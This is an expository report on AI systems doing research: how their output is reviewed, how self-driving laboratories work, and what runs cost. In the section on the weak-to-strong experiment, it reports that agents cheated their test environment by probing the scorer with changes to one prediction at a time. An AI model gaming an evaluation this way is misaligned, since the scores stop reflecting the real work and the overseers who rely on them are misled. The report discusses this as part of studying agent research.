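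Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts audit agents' reviews by checking a random sample of the claims the agents accepted, publishing the error rate, and repeating the audit whenever the models change. If experts check 100 random claims and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 3 percent of the accepted claims are wrong, assuming they would recognize any error in the sample.

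### Human review

In controlled trials, researchers have sent referees manuscripts with planted errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the referees found between a quarter and a third of the errors, and that training helped little. The trials come mainly from medical research, so the rates may differ in other fields. Gusev and Bernal Neira found few comparable measurements for published proofs.

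If each referee independently catches 30 percent of errors, three referees would together miss about 34 percent (0.7³). Real referees probably miss more, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

Some work is also too long or too subtle for referees to verify. Referees spent years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture but could not certify it, which led to the machine-checked version. The generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information theory, appeared in 2010 and was widely used before researchers found a gap in its proof thirteen years later.

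Model review has to be compared with review by human referees, who also make mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect agents to match or beat most human reviewers in some theoretical fields, if they don't already, but they say this still has to be measured. Agents found every error that the two researchers know of in their own project, but no independent human reviewed the work for comparison.

Human referees still have some advantages over AI referees. They are less likely to make the same errors as the system that wrote the paper, and they have a reputation to lose. They may also be better at judging what a result means. In one study of student projects, agents reliably spotted technical faults but missed mistakes that depended on interpretation or context.

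### Whether a result is new

A result can be correct without being new. Lean, for example, will accept a proof of a theorem from 1950. Novelty is hard to check because no search can rule out an earlier paper with the same result. That paper may use different terms, state a more general theorem that implies the result, or be behind a paywall. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that "new" can only mean that nobody found the result in the literature they could access.

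Several 2026 tests examined automated novelty checking. In one, 18 models compared a paper with a possible earlier source and judged the novelty of its task, problem and method. They often reached the right verdict but gave good reasons for it much less often, and they had the most difficulty judging methods. In another, ten scoring systems detected copied or paraphrased claims more reliably than claims whose parts were spread across several earlier papers. In a test of literature search, models found less than a tenth of the hard targets.

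Newer models may do much better on all of these, but they still can't find sources they don't have access to. For example, one tool for screening mathematical results found nothing when the earlier source was missing from the collections it searched.

Checks sometimes miss that a result was already known. One system drew about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers and used automated grading to select 77 results. Its developers obtained expert reviews for only fifteen, and later found that one result was already known. Agents can catch some of these cases themselves because they can read more papers, in more fields, than a person can. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents found that some of their own results were already known, and the researchers set those aside.

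### How a review queue grows

Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take months, based on three days for each of the 45 potential papers and 8 experimental programmes. At that rate, one person would need about 160 working days, or over seven months of full-time work. The researchers consider three days short for a careful check of a full draft.

If a group's agents produce 10 results a week and its members can review 2, the backlog of unreviewed results grows by 8 a week.

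| Time | Produced | Reviewed | Waiting | Time to clear the queue if production stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 40 | 8 | 32 | 16 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 120 | 24 | 96 | 48 weeks |
| 1 year | 520 | 104 | 416 | 4 years |

The group would need five times its reviewing capacity to keep up, or ten times if a better model doubled production. Otherwise, it has to reduce the share of results that people must review. At the current rate of production, other checks would have to settle 80 percent of the results to stop the queue from growing.

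Some scientists already spend a substantial part of the time they save with AI on checking its output. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Of those who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time on checking. This doesn't mean that checking cancels out the gain.

Journals can't clear the backlog of unread results, because peer review assumes that the author has already checked the work. Limiting submissions would help journals but leave the unread results with the people whose agents produced them. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest releasing such results anyway, with each claim labelled by whether a machine, an agent or a person has checked it.

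### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced on 372 open mathematical problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A mathematician who took three days to check each manuscript would need 2,166 working days, or nearly ten years, to check them all. Three days would often be too few, and one of the papers is 199 pages long. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

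About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, which should make checking considerably shorter, though how much it helps depends on what the code proves. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) see little room for manipulation in a paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the function's definition from Lean's main library.

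According to the Xena post, 290 theorems have Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code always covered the main result. Buzzard saw no reason to expect the rest of the code to fail, but as of mid-November nobody had systematically checked all of it.

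OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The withdrawal rate is low, but it reflects only the errors found so far, so it can't be used to estimate how many remain.

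Unchecked results are also risky to build on. One manuscript concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The manuscript's proof depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers independently had a 95 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be about 86 percent.

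It therefore makes sense to start by checking the results that many others depend on. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta function paper, which already has a Lean proof.

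## Research that needs a physical laboratory

An experiment on cells, chemicals or materials uses up supplies, takes hours or days, and often gives a noisy result. Somebody also has to prepare the materials and load the machines. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such experiments with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost.

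Noise adds to the expense because laboratories have to repeat experiments. Suppose a chemist gives a new catalyst a 50 percent chance of working, and the test for it is right 80 percent of the time. One positive result raises the chance to 80 percent, and a second independent one raises it to 94 percent. If the test were right 99 percent of the time, a single positive result would raise the chance to 99 percent.

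### What Adam could do alone

Adam, a robot scientist that began work on yeast genes in the 2000s, is still one of the clearest examples of a machine running physical experiments with little human help. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, but not which genes encoded them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) explains that Adam looked up genes that encode the same enzymes in other organisms, then searched for yeast genes with similar sequences. Each match gave a hypothesis that a particular yeast gene encoded a particular enzyme.

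To test a hypothesis, Adam grew a yeast strain that lacked the gene, with and without a nutrient that should affect its growth if the hypothesis was right. It grew normal yeast the same way for comparison. Instruments tracked each culture's growth by its cloudiness, and software determined whether the difference in growth supported the hypothesis.

People first had to supply a logical model of yeast metabolism, a collection of strains each missing a single gene, and a sealed, room-like enclosure of incubators, liquid handlers and robotic arms. They also wrote the software that turned a hypothesis into a plate layout. After that, the design required them only to restock strains and consumables. In Adam's early work, according to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, the program chose experiments to minimize the total cost of finding all the missing genes.

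Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, but a typical one took four days. More robots would have increased the number of experiments without making any of them faster. A chain of ten experiments, each depending on the last, would still have taken about forty days.

Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. Its builders verified three of those conclusions by hand and found evidence for six more in the literature. Another conclusion was wrong, or at least unjustified. Adam predicted that the gene YIL033C encodes an enzyme that breaks down glutamine, and tests with 11 nutrients seemed to support this. But the gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast did not include that kind of regulation, so more experiments of the same type would only have increased its confidence in its original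 conclusion.

### The cycle in a self-driving laboratory

Adam's experiments tested competing explanations. King contrasts this with self-driving laboratories, like Adam's successor Eve, which mostly search for the best result within a range of possible conditions.

1. People state an objective, such as the highest yield of a chemical, and list what the system may vary, such as temperature and concentration.
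2. An algorithm predicts the results of possible experiments, along with its uncertainty about each, and picks one.
3. Robots carry it out.
4. Instruments measure the result.
5. The algorithm updates its predictions, and the system returns to step 2.

Step 2 has to balance a good result now against information that will help later. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses the choice as a formula, which in words is:

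score = expected value of the result + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk

The weights η, λ and κ determine how much each consideration counts. Here is an invented example with the weights already applied.

| Possible experiment | Value | Information | Cost | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to the best recipe so far | 60 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 57 |
| An untested temperature | 50 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 60 |
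| A promising but unstable reagent | 70 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |

The algorithm picks the untested temperature, although that option has the lowest predicted yield of the three. If the risk weight were half as large, the unstable reagent would have the same score as the untested temperature. The score does not determine whether a person must approve such an experiment.

Several laboratories have closed this loop without a language model. AlphaFlow uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to explore multistep chemistry in tiny channels of liquid. Another system tunes polymer synthesis for conflicting goals. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) counts both as closed loops because their measurements change which experiment comes next. It excludes robots that replay a fixed protocol. In materials science, *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes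 CAMEO, which searches for new inorganic materials by choosing measurements that reveal how composition, structure and properties are related.

Language models make autonomous laboratories easier to instruct. In 2023 Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4 and unrelated to Google's similarly named one, searched the documentation, wrote the code and ran a standard reaction that joins two carbon-based molecules. Setting up an autonomous laboratory requires scientists to write code and configuration files for every instrument. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) presents an agent meant to reduce this work. The agent turns a request in ordinary language into a protocol, checks it and corrects errors.

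*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that language models must still meet the engineering requirements of laboratory automation. It also cites a 2025 study in which a model's ability to answer questions about a field did not reliably predict its competence in the laboratory.

### The A-Lab dispute

A closed loop can also go wrong at the measurement step. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of operation. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

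In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) reviewed the laboratory's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They argued that automated analysis of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable. By their account, about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials in which different elements share positions in the crystal, whereas the predictions had assumed a separate position for each element.

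Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, acknowledged that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The robots did make powders unattended for 17 days, and the critics mainly disputed what the powders were and whether anyone had made them before. Identifying the powders correctly matters a great deal for a system that acts on its own measurements, because it may wrongly record a target as made and stop working on it.

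### GPT-5 in charge of a cloud laboratory

The most detailed account of a language model directing an automated laboratory over many rounds of experiments comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5, released in August 2025, to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, which users control remotely through software. They wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of molecular machinery extracted from cells.

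GPT-5 designed the mixtures. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes, plus controls. The test protein glowed, so an instrument could measure how much of it each recipe had produced. A program then returned the data to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notebook entries and designed the next round. People made many changes between rounds.

| Round | Plates | What people changed or added |
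|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Reworked several stock solutions to make dispensing more accurate |
| 2 | 32 | Bought many of the extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 64 | Afterwards, switched to a different DNA template and prepared the cell extract better |
| 4 | 48 | Gave GPT-5 the internet, a computer, more data and a paper describing the previous record |
| 5 | 62 | Kept a similar approach |
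| 6 | 128 | Used a rubric written by experts to select among GPT-5's designs |

The cheapest recipe cost \$422 per gram of protein, 40 percent less than the best published one, which cost \$698. It also produced 27 percent more protein per litre, 3.04 grams against 2.39. These prices include the reaction's ingredients but not the robots, the staff or the model.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices. Performance jumped in the fourth round, just after the model gained new tools and the staff improved the DNA and cell extract. The figures for the older recipe come from its original publication, so differences between laboratories may account for part of the gap. The main text reports no comparison with a conventional optimization algorithm using the same plates, which would have been the most informative control.

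In the first round, copies of the same recipe often varied by more than 40 percent. GPT-5 criticized the variation in its notebook entries, but fixing it required manual tests on the solutions. The staff diluted some solutions so that the dispenser could handle them more accurately, and altered others that were forming solid particles. Typical variation fell to 17 percent.

GPT-5 made few errors that reached the robots. A validation program rejected designs that broke the rules on volumes, controls or available reagents, and the team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail. Of the 480 plates that ran, only two had fundamental flaws. In one, GPT-5 altered a fixed buffer volume and overfilled the wells. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, so no protein formed.

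A second language model, acting as principal investigator, scored the designs in the first three rounds. High-scoring and low-scoring designs both produced good recipes, and costs kept falling after the team stopped using the scores. This is another reason to be careful with a model's opinion of an experiment that hasn't been run.

The six rounds took six months. Reactions usually incubated for 20 hours, so incubation would have taken only five days in total if all the plates in each round had incubated together. Preparing materials, sharing the machines and improving the process presumably took much of the rest. The last three rounds took two months, which suggests that rounds can go considerably faster once the process is settled. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and consumables, rather than staff, are the main experimental cost in autonomous laboratories, so a model that needs fewer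 experiments would save money.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the record applies to one protein and one production system. When the team tried one of its best recipes on twelve other proteins, only six reached levels visible in a standard laboratory test. The company also says people had to oversee reagent handling and protocol improvements, and that the work may have implications for biosecurity.

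### Robin and Co-Scientist: people at the bench

Robin and Google's Co-Scientist have produced biological findings without controlling any laboratory equipment. They proposed hypotheses, and people chose which ones to test and did the physical work.

Robin is an AI system from FutureHouse, a research organization in San Francisco. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) prompted the system with the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a leading cause of blindness. Robin's agents reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten disease mechanisms with a laboratory test for each, and ranked them. The top-ranked idea was to help certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. The agents then read about 400 more papers and suggested 30 drug candidates.

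Researchers tested the top five, using available fluorescent beads instead of the material Robin had specified for the cells to absorb. A compound called Y-27632 increased absorption. One of the papers Robin had found already reported this effect in similar cells, so the first hit was more a good reading of the literature than a new discovery. Robin then proposed measuring which genes the compound switched on, and the researchers found that the activity of ABCA1, a gene involved in moving fats out of cells, had tripled.

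In the second round, researchers tested ten more candidates, and ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, did better than Y-27632. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysing this kind of data involves deciding which cells to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues note that those decisions can change the conclusions. Robin can run its analysis ten times and combine the answers, which reduces the effect of random variation but does not correct a mistake that all ten runs share.

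Robin did not write protocols detailed enough to execute, and its data analysis relied on prompts from experts. Even so, the project took only two and a half months from the idea for the system to the submitted paper. A version published in *Nature* in May 2026 added tests in cells taken from human retinas and a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm, according to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025, updated May 2026). *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) reports that later sequencing also showed higher ABCA1 activity in cells treated with ripasudil. No patient has yet received either drug for this disease as part of the work.

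Co-Scientist uses Google's Gemini models to generate hypotheses, debate them and rank them in a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, tested its hypotheses in several areas of biomedicine.

| Problem | What experts selected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia | 5 drugs from the 30 top-ranked candidates | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
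| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence | 3 candidates | 1 (KIRA6) inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Targets for treating liver scarring | 3 hypotheses | Drugs for 2 of the targets reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown livers |

The success rates look good, but experts had filtered the candidates first. The study did not test a matching set of drugs that experts chose without Co-Scientist, so it can't show how much the system added.

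The results for KIRA6 also depended heavily on the choice of cells. The drug halved the viability of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar and that of non-cancerous control cells at 180, an 18-fold margin. But for two other types of leukaemia cell, it took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, which would probably harm the control cells more than the leukaemia cells.

In another test, researchers asked Co-Scientist how some pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between bacterial species. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that these pieces of DNA use the tails of different viruses, which matched the researchers' unpublished discovery. This is strong evidence that the system can find a good explanation. But the researchers already knew that the question had an interesting answer, and their experiments had established that answer.

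According to Nature Asia, both teams say that a scientist would always be involved and that any treatments from Robin's work would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Those stages could take far longer than the months Robin saved.

### Discoveries in data that already exist

Kosmos, built by Edison Scientific, avoids the laboratory by working on data that people have already collected. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, and the system runs for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In each cycle of a run, agents analyse data and search the literature in parallel, then record what they find in a shared model of the problem. In an average run, they read 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code.

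Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4 percent of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5 percent for statements based on data analysis and 82.1 percent for those based on the literature, but only 57.9 percent for those that interpreted the two together. The last figure is very uncertain because it appears to represent 11 of 19 statements, but discoveries would usually appear in this kind of statement.

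Academic collaborators estimated that a full run did the equivalent of about six months of their own work. Mitchener and colleagues also calculated a figure of 4.1 months, allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis. Reading 1,500 papers at that rate takes 375 hours, over half of the total, and a specialist would probably not need to read most of them. Both estimates measure the effort saved rather than the value of the findings.

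The paper presents seven findings, each supported by a domain expert's independent analysis. Three reproduced results that Kosmos had not accessed during its runs, and four were new. One of the new findings is statistical evidence that high levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart.

One of the reproduced findings shows what a system without a laboratory can't do. Researchers had cooled mice by activating particular brain cells, then measured chemicals in their brains to learn why cooling protects against injury. Kosmos analyzed the same data and reached the researchers' main conclusion, that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also tried to rule out that the brain was making new ones, but it couldn't, because the researchers had measured amounts at only a single moment. Answering that question would require an experiment with measurements over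 time, which a person would have to run.

### Which parts have run unattended

The systems divide the work between machines and people in quite different ways.

| System | Question | Choice of experiments | Physical work | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | People fixed its type | Adam | Robots, with people restocking supplies | Adam |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | People | GPT-5, within preset limits | Robots, with people writing protocols and preparing reagents | GPT-5 |
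| Robin | People named the disease | Robin proposed, people selected | People | Robin, with prompts from experts |
| Co-Scientist | People | Co-Scientist proposed, experts selected | People | People |
| Kosmos | People | None, since the data already existed | None | Kosmos |

Automated systems have chosen an experiment, run it, measured the result and chosen again with little human help when every experiment was a variation on the same procedure. Adam grew yeast in different nutrients, and Ginkgo's robots mixed different recipes in identical plates. None of these systems has taken an open question, set up a new kind of experiment to answer it, and kept the equipment working without people. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that a robotic laboratory can be highly integrated but limited to a narrow set of movements, or dexterous but hard to connect to an agent.

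Better models will probably speed up planning and analysis first, since those already run on computers. Better models may also reduce the number of experiments needed, but they will not shorten a 20-hour incubation. Gusev and Bernal Neira urge institutions to decide now how they would respond if self-driving laboratories made experiments cheap.

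## What one run costs

Published prices for a single run of an AI scientist range from about \$10 to several million dollars. Both the problems and the expenses counted vary. The full cost includes inference compute, experimental compute, failed attempts, and the time people spend reviewing the results. None of the prices below includes human review.

### What the published prices cover

The lowest cost figures come from runs with very small experiments or count only language model use. According to Lu and colleagues, the first version of The AI Scientist cost about \$10 to \$15 per paper in 2024, when it made small changes to programs that people had supplied. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) reports a similar total, \$8 to \$16, for a system running on the open model Qwen-72B. Building a structured record of the field was the most expensive phase, at \$3 to \$5, while evaluation, writing and review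 together cost \$1 to \$2. The breakdown lists calls to the model but no costs for experimental hardware.

Runs aimed at well-known hard problems are at the other extreme. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about \$100,000 of model use.

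In September about ten thousand OpenAI agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They proved that the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. OpenAI did not give a price, but Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate of several million to about ten million dollars at list prices.

| Run | Date | Price | What it includes |
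|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, first version | 2024 | \$10–15 per paper | The whole run, with small experiments |
| FARS | Early 2026 | \$186,000 for 166 papers, or \$1,120 each | Tokens and the GPU cluster |
| HAWK attack | July 2026 | About \$100,000 | Model use |
| ScientistTwo | September 2026 | \$3,765 per problem | Tokens and rented virtual machines |
| Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarms | September 2026 | \$800 a month in subscriptions | Model use worth over \$15,000 at metered prices in four weeks |
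| Navier–Stokes proof | September 2026 | Several million to ten million dollars (outside estimate) | Model use at list prices |
| Riemann hypothesis proof | November 2026 | Undisclosed | – |

The two prices for the swarms differ by a factor of about 19, although they are for the same work. Subscriptions come with usage caps, and Gusev and Bernal Neira spent most of their calendar time waiting for the caps to reset. One provider reset its caps repeatedly during the project, so the agents got more usage than the plans normally allow. Neither price is what the computation cost the provider. For the Navier–Stokes run, the same outside estimate includes a guess that OpenAI itself spent only about \$1 million on computing.

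The split between inference and experiment costs also varies. The FARS total combines the two, but Tang and colleagues report enough to estimate each. The deployment ran for 417 hours on a cluster of 160 GPUs, for a total of 66,720 GPU-hours, or about 400 per paper. At an assumed price of \$2 per GPU-hour for the whole cluster throughout the run, the GPUs would have cost about \$133,000 of the \$186,000 total, leaving \$53,000 for 21.6 billion tokens.

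A ScientistTwo run costs more the longer it takes, and runs average two and a half days per problem. Most of that time is spent refining ideas and running the experiments called for in the simulated reviews. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that university laboratories and independent researchers may be unable to afford the system, and suggest replacing the commercial models with open ones.

Spending more does not reliably produce a better paper. When Gaddipati and colleagues compared six older systems, neither cost nor token use predicted quality. Human reviewers preferred the cheapest system to the most resource-intensive one, which used 38 times as many input tokens. But the reviewers read only ten papers, and only one came from one of the systems, so this is weak evidence about the value of compute in general.

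### The price of a usable paper

A price per paper can be misleading if most of the papers are unusable. A more informative figure is the cost per usable result:

cost per usable result = (compute per output + review hours × wage) ÷ share of outputs that pass

The division accounts for the failures, since every usable paper has to pay for the papers that did not pass.

Compute for FARS cost \$1,120 per paper. People reviewed most of the papers, and 16 of the 140 reviewed (11.4 percent) reached the threshold for acceptance. Compute alone therefore cost about \$9,800 per paper that reached the threshold (1,120 ÷ 0.114). Among papers with two or more reviews, only 2 of 95 passed, which raises the figure to about \$53,000.

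Review adds a good deal to the cost of a run. Two three-hour reviews per paper would cost \$900 at \$150 an hour, the wage that METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, uses for a junior AI researcher.

| Share of papers that pass | Compute only | Compute and review |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 140 | \$9,800 | \$17,700 |
| 2 of 95 | \$53,000 | \$96,000 |

The figure in the first row is probably too low, because most of those 16 papers had only one review. The second row is based on a strict standard. The FARS reviewers were volunteers, so the project's bill doesn't include their work. At three hours and \$450 per review, their 282 reviews would have cost about \$127,000, more than two thirds of the cost of producing the papers.

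Cheaper compute can only reduce part of this cost. Even if compute were free, a usable FARS paper would still cost about \$7,900 in review at the higher pass rate. Doubling the share of papers that pass would halve both the compute and review costs per usable paper.

Having a model screen the papers before people read them would save little money at the error rates of the automated reviewer that Lu and colleagues built. In its 2025 test, that reviewer rejected 17 percent of good papers and accepted 52 percent of weak ones. About 11 of every 100 FARS papers would be good, and the screen would pass 9 or 10 of them along with 46 weak papers. People would read about 56 papers instead of 100, but the total cost per usable paper would fall only from \$17,700 to about \$17,100. The saving is small because the screen rejects some good papers that cost money to produce, so a more accurate screen would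 save more.

ScientistTwo costs over three times as much per attempt as FARS but may be cheaper per usable paper. It succeeded on 86 of 107 problems, and an AI reviewer not used in its development accepted 62 of the resulting papers. If every attempt cost \$3,765 and human review cost \$900 per finished paper, a usable paper would cost about \$7,700. The comparison with FARS is loose because an AI reviewer decided which papers counted as usable here, and ScientistTwo starts from a problem that already has a published method to beat. The \$3,765 average may also leave out failed attempts, since Nam and colleagues calculated it from 33 NeurIPS problems and the system succeeded on 33 of the 38 it tried.

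### When review costs more than the research

Compute was a small part of the full cost of Gusev and Bernal Neira's project. They allow three working days to review each item. At eight hours a day and \$150 an hour, reviewing all their output would cost about \$191,000, nearly 13 times the metered price of the model use behind it. The ratio to the \$800 monthly subscription bill is far higher.

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can do much of the checking. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates the costs of solving problems and formalizing the solutions from the limited information that AI companies have released. On average, solving an open problem cost \$110 in inference compute, based on nine problems, and formalizing a solution in Lean cost \$940, based on 49. Formalizing a proof for machine checking therefore cost over eight times as much as finding it,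 though the two averages don't cover all the same problems.

Even so, \$940 is much less than the \$3,600 that three days of a person's time would cost at METR's wage. The saving is a little smaller in practice, because a person still has to check the formal statement.

Binder's estimates of computation, converted to dollars at the same rate, range from roughly \$7 to \$330 for solving a problem and from \$10 to \$8,200 for formalizing one. His averages cover only successful solutions. If one attempt in ten succeeded and the failures cost as much as the successes, each solved problem would cost \$1,100 rather than \$110.

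*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) gives a higher figure for OpenAI's results of August 2026, a few thousand dollars of tokens for long-open problems. The problems may have been harder, and tokens usually sell for more than the computation behind them costs.

### Famous problems

Binder estimates that the Navier–Stokes run used \$2.7 million of compute, about 24,000 times his average for a solved problem. That is more than the problem's \$1 million prize, which OpenAI has said it will not claim.

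Translating the proof into Lean took another 17 hours. A reader commenting under *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) put the cost of that step at \$1 million to \$2 million, without giving a source. The reader compared this with an estimate that human mathematicians would need 132,800 person-hours, which would cost about \$20 million at METR's wage. If both estimates are roughly right, agents formalized the proof for a tenth or less of what human mathematicians would have cost.

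A run on a famous problem is not always expensive. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. The model proved that more than 66 percent of them do, up from about 42 percent. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, it wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics, compared with 130 billion output tokens in the Navier–Stokes run.

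The outside estimate for Navier–Stokes implies a list price of very roughly \$25 to \$75 per million output tokens. At that rate, 31 million tokens would cost about \$800 to \$2,300. The actual cost was probably higher, because the token count may leave out some of the model's reasoning, and people also spent time condensing and checking the argument.

There is no reliable cost figure for the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, has not disclosed how much of the company's computing power he used, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. The title's claim is plausible, but nobody has published the numbers to test it.

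The proof's length is little help in estimating its cost. If each of its 17 million lines of Lean contains 20 tokens, writing the final file once would cost roughly \$8,500 to \$25,500 at the same list prices. But most of the spending would have gone on searching for a proof and on failed attempts, which the file doesn't record.

The proof shows how much a machine check can save. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified every step with several Lean proof checkers and announced the result the day after the proof appeared. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages. A mathematician reading ten of those pages an hour would need 25,000 hours, which would cost \$3.75 million.

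### Compared with human labour

Thompson (2026) argues in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that cost, rather than a successful demonstration, decides whether a firm replaces human work with AI. For research papers, whether AI is cheaper depends heavily on the share of papers that pass and on whose time the AI replaces.

Binder estimates that a paper takes about 0.37 years of full-time research, which would cost \$111,000 at 2,000 working hours a year and \$150 an hour. A usable FARS paper costs less, at \$17,700 to \$96,000 with review. But graduate students do much of academic research, and they cost far less. At \$40 an hour, the human paper costs about \$30,000 and the FARS paper \$12,000 to \$65,000. FARS would then be much cheaper if usable papers are counted leniently, but over twice as expensive if they are counted strictly.

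This comparison treats all usable papers as equal, but they aren't. FARS papers are short, while Binder's estimate is a rough average for mathematics papers. Some human-written papers also don't meet the standard of a leading conference.

Costs are easier to compare when people and agents work on the same problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports an experiment at Anthropic in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents studied how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. This AI safety question stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

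The score was the "performance gap recovered". It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. For example, if the weak teacher scores 60 percent and training on correct labels gives 80 percent, a method that reaches 75 percent recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23 on a task about which of two chat responses people prefer. The agents then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. Anthropic says this cost about \$18,000 in tokens and model training, or \$22 per agent-hour.

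The agents got a much better score than the researchers for roughly the same money. The researchers' time would have cost about \$16,800 at METR's wage, assuming eight-hour days. An agent-hour cost about one seventh as much as a researcher's hour, but the agents used about seven times as many hours.

The comparison favoured the agents in some respects. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' code. People also gave each agent a different broad direction, which sped up progress. The \$18,000 excludes the time people spent building the test environment and patching it when the agents found ways to cheat. In one case, agents worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

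The winning method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, so its gains were not limited to the original test. But when the team tried another of the agents' best methods on Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. An \$18,000 result on small models may therefore need more spending before a company can use it.

Later work at Anthropic looks better on this point. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways of correcting the behaviour of an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, and in 60 hours brought its safety scores close to those of the company's production models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also used a much larger human baseline, giving 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each. At METR's wage, that baseline alone would cost up to \$33,600, which helps explain why so few studies have a good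 one.

### The expenditure horizon

Comparing agents and people at a single budget can mislead, because agents often do well at first and then stall, while people keep finding improvements. To account for this, METR proposed in July 2026 measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only when the budget is below that amount.

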